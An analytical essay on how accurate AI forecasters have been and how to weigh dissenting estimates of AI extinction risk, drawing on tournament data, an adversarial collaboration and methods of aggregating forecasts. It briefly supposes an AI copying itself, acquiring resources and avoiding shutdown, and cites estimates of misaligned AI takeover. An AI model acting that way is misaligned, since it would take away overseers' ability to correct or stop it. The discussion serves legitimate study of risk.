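Kokotajlo has one of the best records of the people who expected fast progress. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about the next five years of AI. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) reviews the story with him. He predicted that models would write notes to themselves before answering, which they now do, and that companies would combine models into groups that divide up work and check one another. He expected AI assistants to arrive in 2026 and hundreds of millions of people to use chatbots regularly, and by his account billions now do. He also predicted US limits on chip sales to China, although he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022.

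His predictions about politics and manufacturing were worse. He expected a flood of AI propaganda, and thought political groups would by now have separate internets with their own AI systems. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse. He also thought agents would learn partly by playing games such as Diplomacy, but companies trained them on mathematics, programming and web research.

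The essay gives too few probabilities for us to compute a Brier score, and Kokotajlo graded his own predictions with a sympathetic interviewer. He says he was somewhat lucky to get the exact years right. But he published the essay in advance, and several of its successful predictions were well outside what most people expected in 2021, so it is much better evidence than one famous call picked out afterwards.

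Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), described AI automating its own development during 2027 and soon far surpassing people. The team thought 2027 was the single most likely year for this, but their median dates were later. According to Wiblin, they expected AI to surpass the best programmers about a year and a half later than it does in the scenario.

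In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace. By July they had raised the estimate to about 75%. The SWE-bench score, for example, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%, but OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the overall pace at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

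These grades depend on how one averages the predictions. The 65% figure is based on averages within each category. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The scenario's original graph of time horizons also contained an error. Actual time horizons grew at 66% of the pace on the published graph, but at 104% of the pace that the underlying model implied. The 66% figure is fairer for scoring the published forecast, while the 104% figure is more useful for judging the reasoning behind it.

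Even though progress ran at 75% of the pace it predicted, the scenario was more accurate than most of its critics. It was closer to reality than any forecast of less than half its pace, but a forecast of 60% of its pace would have beaten it.

More recently, the forecasters behind the scenario have themselves been too cautious. METR estimated in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put this acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. METR's estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up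 were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

This year Kokotajlo has twice moved his median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's programmers earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April and then to November 2027 in August. An economic panel that kept revising its forecasts in the same direction would look slow to respond to news. But at the end of 2025 his group had moved its dates later by one to two years, so someone who extrapolated from that revision would have wrongly expected the dates to move later again.

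Kokotajlo stood out less among people who share his outlook. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, he came 41st of 413 people in the AI Digest survey. His worst result was on RE-Bench, where he expected too much progress. Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster, came third. She overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, but forecast revenue of only about $17 billion.

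Her forecasts for 2026 were too cautious about mathematics. She thought that at the end of the year AI would probably still be unable to write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal would publish. She was about 80% confident in forecasts of this kind. A forecaster can therefore be too bullish one year and still rank near the top, then be too cautious the next.

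The heads of AI companies have tended to predict advances too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks three of their forecasts for 2025 as wrong. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any person, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce. The site collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so it probably makes company leaders look less accurate than a full list of their forecasts would.

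Todd judges company leaders less harshly, finding that they were only slightly too optimistic and that things they expected within six months usually happened in six to 18. A yes-or-no grade treats a forecast that comes true a year late the same as one that never comes true. Suppose a company leader expects something in six months, a cautious expert expects it in five years, and it happens after 18 months. The leader missed the deadline but was off by one year, while the expert was off by three and a half. Company leaders also have a commercial reason to promise fast progress, so a reader might sensibly add some delay to their forecasts and still expect progress sooner than most experts do.

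It is too early to judge some of their bigger forecasts. In early 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI in three to five years, and Amodei thought "a country of geniuses in a data centre" was likely in two to three years.

In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to correctly predict the coming progress in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, probably the best-known AI sceptic, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus was wrong, but his view was a blunter version of something close to the consensus, since LEAP's experts gave a Millennium problem only a 10% chance of being solved by 2027.

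Marcus has been more successful when writing about reliability. In a March 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he argued that making models bigger would not be enough to make them reason dependably. The title now looks wrong, because benchmark scores have kept rising steeply. But the narrower claim is harder to dismiss, since many of the later gains came from new kinds of training and from giving models more time to think. Kokotajlo had also predicted in 2021 that companies would turn from making models bigger to making them work longer on each answer. He and Marcus disagreed much more about how far the new methods would take AI.

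Marcus and *AI 2027* also made similar forecasts about the AI agents of 2025. Marcus predicted at the start of that year that agents would attract a lot of hype but remain unreliable, and *AI 2027* described them as impressive in theory but unreliable in practice. Both were right, so this forecast doesn't help us decide which of them to trust about 2027.

### Jobs and growth

People who expected AI to have little effect on the wider economy by now have mostly been right. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on output or employment by 2026, and that there have been none. Kokotajlo also predicted in a 2021 essay that AI would not be raising economic growth in 2026.

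The clearest failure on the other side came in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that AI would do better than radiologists within five years and that "people should stop training radiologists now". AI Forecast Ledger quotes figures from the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, which counted 30,723 radiologists in the United States in 2014 and 36,024 in 2023, an increase of 17.3%. These figures show that Hinton gave bad career advice, but not whether software could read scans better than radiologists by 2021. Hospitals might keep hiring radiologists even if it could, because radiologists do other work and cheaper scans may increase demand for them.

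A forecaster can therefore predict AI's abilities accurately and still be wrong about jobs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Wiblin quotes, observed that models were becoming impressive as fast as the optimists predicted but useful only as fast as the sceptics predicted. By that account, the optimists were right about test scores but not about the economy.

Revenue is an exception to this division. It depends on whether customers find AI useful enough to pay for, yet it grew faster than nearly everyone expected. LEAP's superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies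 by the end of the year may be too high. Still, $100 billion is small compared with the American economy's annual output of about $30 trillion, so revenue can grow very fast for some time before it noticeably affects national statistics.

The lack of large effects on jobs so far is also weak evidence about later years. If an optimist gave a 95% chance that employment would look normal in 2026 and a sceptic gave 99%, a normal year favours the sceptic by only 1.04 to 1. Ten such years, if independent, would favour the sceptic by only about 1.5 to 1. A forecast that AI will have transformed employment by a certain date is a much better test, and most such forecasts are for 2030 or later.

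## How much weight to give minority views on AI risk

Nobody can yet score forecasts of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and nobody could score them if it did. Judging how seriously to take a dissenter therefore requires weaker evidence, such as the person's record on shorter-term questions. Dissenters are also harder to identify, because well-informed groups give estimates that differ by a factor of 10 or even 100.

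### The long-range forecasts from 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included the AI benchmark questions discussed earlier, also collected forecasts of disasters. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The table gives the median estimates for disasters caused by AI.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
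|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters', but waiting until 2030 will hardly help to settle who was right. The superforecasters gave a 99.99% chance of no catastrophe by then and the experts gave 99.65%, so if none occurs, the result will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.003 to 1.

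*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side moved the other much in four months of discussion, although the organisers rewarded good arguments. People who were very worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence to confirm their views when there is little risk of being proved wrong. But it also fits people who think AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable than humans, and so expect nothing unusual before then.

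Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only part of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The ratio between the two estimates fell from about nine to six, but the gap in percentage points grew.

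The organisers could not reward accuracy on questions about 2100, so they rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say. Among both experts and superforecasters, those who did this well tended to give lower estimates of risk. The fifth of the experts who did it best put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for all the experts. This would be a good reason to prefer the lower figures if people who predict other forecasters' opinions well also predict the distant future well, but there is little evidence on whether they do. The superforecasters had an advantage mainly in predicting one another, perhaps because many already knew how the others think.

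Very small probabilities are also hard to elicit. Members of the public gave a median estimate of 5% for the risk of extinction in one version of the question and 1 in 15 million in another, which used odds and different examples. Experts are probably less suggestible, but a difference between 0.1% and 0.5% may still reflect how the question was asked more than what anyone believes.

### Twenty-two people who tried to resolve the disagreement

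One explanation for the gap was that the two sides had not listened to each other properly. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It took place in April and May 2023 and brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder that paid for the study.

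The sceptics read essays that made the case for concern and could question AI risk experts. Every two weeks, participants had a call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

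| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. These three had responded more to the news than to the sceptics' arguments. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. In a final survey, both groups summarised the other side's case well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem.

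The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

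Part of the reason is that a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by their likelihood. A sceptic who says 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising that to 1%. The sceptics thought METR had only about a 1% chance of finding such abilities, but if it did, they would raise their estimate about tenfold, to 1%. The answer to a question can therefore have a small expected effect on an estimate but a large effect if it is surprising.

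The two sides agreed about more than their estimates for 2100 suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a broader set of bad outcomes within the next thousand years, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. They disagreed much more about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

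Many sceptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong in sequence. Disagreements about each step multiply, so they can produce a much larger difference in the final estimate. Suppose a disaster needs six steps, each of which depends on the ones before. Someone who gives each step a one in three chance ends up at 0.14%, while someone who gives each a 77% chance ends up at 21%. These are close to the final medians of the sceptics and the concerned group. Some concerned participants replied that survival also needs many things to go right, so breaking either outcome into steps can make it look unlikely.

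### Estimates from 2026

More recent estimates differ just as much, partly because they describe different events.

| Who | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, March | AI causes extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | about 3% |
| Experts on the LEAP panel, May–June | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
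| 59 people at a February summit on existential risk | Extinction or permanent loss of human power by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, September | AI kills all humans within a decade | more than 10% |

The first figure comes from a later version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), and the second from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). An extinction estimate of 3% matches the AI experts' median in the 2022 tournament but is eight times the superforecasters' median. It is also below the lowest answer at the summit, which was 5%, although the summit's question covered more outcomes.

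Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, is a clear dissenter compared with the LEAP panel. He gives a 10% chance that everyone will die by about 2036, while the panel's median expert, even assuming rapid progress, gives only a 5% chance that a disaster will kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger's view is less unusual among people who work on existential risk, though one summit attendee who was very worried about humans losing power still put the chance of extinction below 10%.

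Some warnings are too vague to place on a probability scale. Paul Christiano said in September that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Readers might take that to mean anything from 1% to 50%.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that figures like Hubinger's sound scientific but aren't based on data. Nobody can calculate the risk from a record of past cases, but this limitation also applies to the sceptics' 0.12%. With a number, other people can at least see how far apart two forecasters are and what the estimate would imply for a decision. Shendruk also describes Hubinger's estimate as a forecast for 2030, but Hubinger gave it for the next decade, so the description makes it sound more extreme than it was.

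Superforecasters are concerned about some kinds of AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Both superforecasters and experts think that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of happening by 2035. That is soon enough to test their forecasts, but a disaster that kills 50 people would be weak evidence about the chance of one that kills billions.

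### Whether a good record on AI progress should count

The people who expected fast AI progress have mostly been right about test scores. Many of them also think AI is very dangerous, but their success at predicting test scores may not mean they are right about the danger.

The most direct evidence comes from the 2022 tournament, where participants' accuracy on the 38 questions resolved so far had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-range risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found this for every long-range risk it checked, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The result counts against the idea that better forecasters give lower estimates of AI risk, and it doesn't support the idea that they give higher ones.

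But the test could easily have missed a real relation. With 169 participants, a correlation must be about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance. Short-run scores also contain a lot of luck. If only 30% of the variation in those scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.25 between skill and risk estimates would be measured as about 0.14. Only four of the 38 questions were about the AI results that surprised people, so the scores mainly measure skill at forecasting other things, such as the price of hydrogen.

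There is still a reasonable argument for giving more weight to people who worry about AI risk. The chance of a disaster by 2100 depends partly on how fast AI progresses, and some sceptics rejected high estimates because they thought 2100 was too soon. Their view that the world usually changes slowly also made them doubt arguments with many steps. If that view led them to underestimate AI progress, it may have misled them about the risk too.

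The counterargument is that fast progress and high risk are separate claims. Someone may foresee a powerful technology and still misjudge whether people can control it. Participants in the adversarial collaboration treated the claims as largely separate, since progress in many AI abilities did little to change either side's estimate of risk. Accuracy on one subject has also failed to carry over to others. The tournament's experts predicted AI benchmarks better than superforecasters did but climate technology worse, and Kokotajlo's 2021 story was much more accurate about AI models than about politics.

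A simple calculation shows how both arguments can be partly right. Suppose a reader in 2022 considers three views of AI.

| View | Initial confidence | Chance it gave to the fast progress that followed | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 60% | 10% | 33% |
| Fast and safe | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Fast and dangerous | 10% | 30% | 17% |

The reader should become more confident that AI progress is fast and dangerous, because the view that it is slow has become less likely. But the view that progress is fast and safe predicted the test scores and gains equally well, so it is still three times as likely as the dangerous one. If the chance of disaster is 20% on the dangerous view and 0.5% on the other two, the overall risk rises from 2.45% to 3.75%. A reader who adopted the worried group's 20% because that group was right about progress would be ignoring the people who were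 also right about progress but weren't worried.

Fast progress can also raise a reader's estimate of the risk without making them trust any forecaster more. A reader who accepts the LEAP experts' estimates of 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and thinks the two equally likely, should put the risk at 6%. If they then become convinced that progress will be rapid, they should raise it to 10%. Raising it further because the worried group predicted rapid progress would partly count the same evidence twice.

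In its summary of the collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute asks how much we should trust whichever side turns out to be right about AI in 2030. That should depend on which questions that side gets right. An AI's high score on a mathematics test is equally likely whether AI is safe or dangerous. An AI that copies itself to avoid being shut down, or years of more capable models that never try to, would be much more relevant to the dispute.

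### Three ways to combine ten estimates

Suppose nine forecasters put the risk of a disaster at 0.5% and one puts it at 20%. The median is 0.5% and the mean is 2.45%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability to odds, multiplies the ten odds together and takes the tenth root:

odds = (0.005/0.995)^0.9 × (0.20/0.80)^0.1 = 0.0074

This is a probability of about 0.74%. The table shows how the three methods respond when one person's estimate changes.

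| Ten estimates | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0.5%, one at 20% | 0.5% | 0.74% | 2.45% |
| Nine at 0.5%, one at 50% | 0.5% | 0.85% | 5.45% |
| Eight at 0.5%, one at 20%, one at 0.0000001% | 0.5% | 0.16% | 2.40% |

In the median, the dissenter counts as one vote for "higher than 0.5%", no matter how much higher. That makes sense if an outlying answer is probably a typing error or a misunderstanding of the question, as one answer in the adversarial collaboration was. But a dissenter who really knows something can't affect the median until several others agree.

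Taking the mean treats each forecaster as equally likely to have the right probability, so it gives a one in ten chance that the true risk is 20%. The dissenter's forecast accounts for 2 of the mean's 2.45 percentage points, more than four times as much as the other nine together. In the terms used earlier, the dissent gets an information weight of a tenth relative to the other nine. If the dissenter has misread the evidence, the mean is far too high.

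The geometric mean of odds treats each estimate as a measure of how strong the evidence is, and averages those measures. The dissenter's odds are about 50 times everyone else's, but with a tenth of the weight they raise the combined odds by only 48%. This method is very sensitive to people who are nearly certain that nothing will happen. The 0.0000001% in the last row is the lowest initial estimate that a sceptic in the collaboration actually gave. One such forecaster cuts the combined estimate by more than three-quarters and has a larger effect than the dissenter who says 20%. A forecaster who answered exactly zero would reduce it to zero, whatever the others said.

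The best method depends on why the dissenter disagrees. If the dissenter has a good, specific argument that the others haven't considered, something closer to the mean is appropriate. If all ten have seen the same arguments and differ mostly in temperament, the geometric mean of odds seems more sensible. Extremizing the result would be a mistake in either case, since a = 2 would turn the mean of 2.45% into 0.06%.

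The choice of panel can matter as much as the method. The organisers invited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. At the end of the collaboration, the highest forecast among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%, so the median of all 22 was 2.2%, a figure nobody had given. The mean was about 12%. One more sceptic would have made the median 2% or less, and one more concerned participant would have made it at least 2.4%.

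### Deferring to other informed people

The dissenter who says 20% also has to decide how much weight to give the other nine. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has written about forecasting, argues in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017) that people should give their own opinion about the same weight as that of anyone equally well informed. If two equally good thermometers disagree, it would be odd to trust one more because you own it. Lewis distinguishes how things look to a person from what that person should believe after considering everyone's views. The dissenter could keep saying that the arguments point to 20%, and keep developing them, but should bet and plan using a figure that combines everyone's views.

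*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains a formal result behind this idea, the economist Robert Aumann's proof that rational people can't knowingly disagree if they started with the same beliefs and each knows the other's current estimate. It also notes doubts about how far the proof applies to real disputes, particularly because it assumes identical starting beliefs. That assumption clearly didn't hold in the collaboration, where the sceptics began from how rarely the world changes suddenly, and the concerned group from how often the arrival of humans had led to the extinction of large animals.

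Another problem for Lewis's position is that nine people who read the same essay and accepted the same objection may deserve little more weight than one. If everybody published only the combined figure, the group would lose the variety that makes averaging useful, as happened on Estimize when users looked at each other's forecasts. Lewis's distinction avoids this loss if people report both figures, but public statements about AI risk rarely include both.

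Eliezer Yudkowsky gives almost the opposite advice in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He accepts that it is very hard to beat a stock price, because anyone who knows better can make money by trading, which corrects the price. Many institutions have no such mechanism. His main example is the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he thought was much too tight. An outsider who saw this could not profit by correcting it, and the bank's officials would not lose their own money by being wrong. He argues that in such cases a careful person can reasonably trust their own reasoning, or that of the economists they find most convincing, over the official view.

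This is good advice about where to look for mistakes, but it doesn't show that a particular dissenter has found one. A crank can also point out that professors have little incentive to listen. Japan later loosened its policy and Yudkowsky thought the results supported him, but this is one success that he chose to write about. He recommends making many small predictions to learn how reliable one's judgment is. This is sensible, but those predictions can't directly test an estimate for 2100.

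Both sides of the AI risk debate also have weak incentives to be accurate. The superforecasters' low estimates didn't come from a market in which someone could profit by correcting them, and nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. But the worried experts have no stronger incentive to be right, and they may lose friends or funding if they become much less worried. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a reason to distrust both groups' median estimates, but it doesn't show whether either is too high or too low.

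### How people come to be in each group

Lewis's advice works only if we know whose opinions to count, and people don't join expert groups at random. Suppose 1,000 machine learning researchers have equally good information, and 100 of them put the risk from AI at 20% while the other 900 put it at 0.5%. If half of the worried researchers and 2% of the others go into AI safety, the field will have 50 worried researchers and 18 unworried ones. Its median estimate will be 20%, compared with 0.5% among all 1,000 researchers, even though its members know no more about the risk than the rest.

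Selection of this kind probably affected the 2022 tournament. About 42% of its domain experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Concern about AI risk is common in that movement. But selection affected the superforecasters too. They earned the title on questions that mostly had answers within a year or so, and on such questions it is usually right to expect nothing dramatic. The same expectation may be a poor guide to a technology without precedent.

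Skilled forecasters don't always give low estimates either. In 2022, 13 members of Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record, put the chance that a misaligned AI would take over by 2100 at 25%. That figure is closer to the concerned group's estimates than to those of the tournament's superforecasters, although a takeover isn't the same as extinction.

Another objection is that the unworried experts may not know the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with basic AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about a catastrophe. Learning the ideas may make people worried, or people already worried may be more likely to read about them. The collaboration provides some evidence against the first explanation, at least for superforecasters, since the sceptics spent a median of 80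 hours on the subject and hardly changed their views. But they were chosen because they had already heard some of the arguments and remained sceptical.

Staff at AI companies are selected both for and against concern about AI risk. People who think the work is reckless may refuse to join or leave, as a colleague of Hubinger's did shortly before Hubinger gave his estimate, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Anthropic also attracts people who already care about AI risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned risks of roughly 10% to 25% while their companies continue to develop AI. Such a warning looks more credible because it seems to go against their commercial interests, but it also signals to investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

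Selection effects don't show that a group's estimate is wrong, but they do mean that 50 worried safety researchers shouldn't be counted as 50 independent reasons to worry. A reader would learn more from someone whose estimate is unusual for their own group, such as a superforecaster who says 10% or a safety researcher who says 0.5%, especially if that person changed their mind and can explain why.

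### When an unlikely forecast should change a decision

A reader may think that a dissenter is probably wrong and still have good reason to act on the warning. A precaution is worth its cost if

probability of disaster > cost of the precaution / (loss from the disaster × share of the risk removed)

Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $200 billion. The precaution is worth taking if the chance of disaster is above 1/(200 × 0.5), or 1%. In the example with ten forecasters, the median of 0.5% and the geometric mean of 0.74% are below this threshold, but the mean of 2.45% is above it. Someone who uses the mean would therefore take the precaution because of the one dissenter, even though they still think the other nine are probably right and put the chance of no disaster at 97.55%.

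Giving the dissenter's 20% forecast about 2.6% of the weight raises the estimated risk from 0.5% to the 1% threshold. A reader who gives it 3%, well under a tenth, should therefore take the precaution. If the precaution removed only a tenth of the risk, however, the threshold would be 5%, and the dissenter's forecast would need 23% of the weight. Whether to act can depend more on how well the precaution works than on whose forecast is better.

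This helps explain why people who disagree about AI risk sometimes agree about what to do. One sceptic in the collaboration thought a 1% chance of losing most of humanity justified the same policies as a 25% chance. Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament had very different estimates of AI risk, but both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks.

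Other decisions do depend on who is right. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers whether faster scientific progress is worth the dangers it may bring. The tournament's domain experts implied a yearly risk of death from new dangers that was 18 times as high as the superforecasters' figure. This difference hardly changed the value of science, because both figures were small compared with its benefits. The experts' implied risk of extinction was 143 times as high as the superforecasters', which could change the answer for a reader who expects civilisation to have a long future. The paper favours the superforecasters' figures.

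If the possible loss is large enough, the threshold for acting becomes so low that almost any dissenter could seem to justify almost any precaution. One safeguard is to give the same weight to dissenters who think the precaution is dangerous. Suppose the precaution is a pause by the leading AI company, which would halve a risk of 2.45%, removing about 1.2 percentage points. If one forecaster in ten thinks the pause would add 15 points by giving the lead to a less careful company, giving that view a tenth of the weight adds 1.5 points. The pause would then do more harm than good on average, even before counting its cost.

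A minority that is less worried than everyone else can also decide the outcome by acting on its view. Suppose ten companies could each run an experiment whose risks outweigh its benefits, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe enough. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 65%, and all of humanity would share the danger. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* compares this problem to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value, so sensible bidders bid less. A company that finds it alone is willing to run the experiment should likewise raise its estimate of the risk before deciding.
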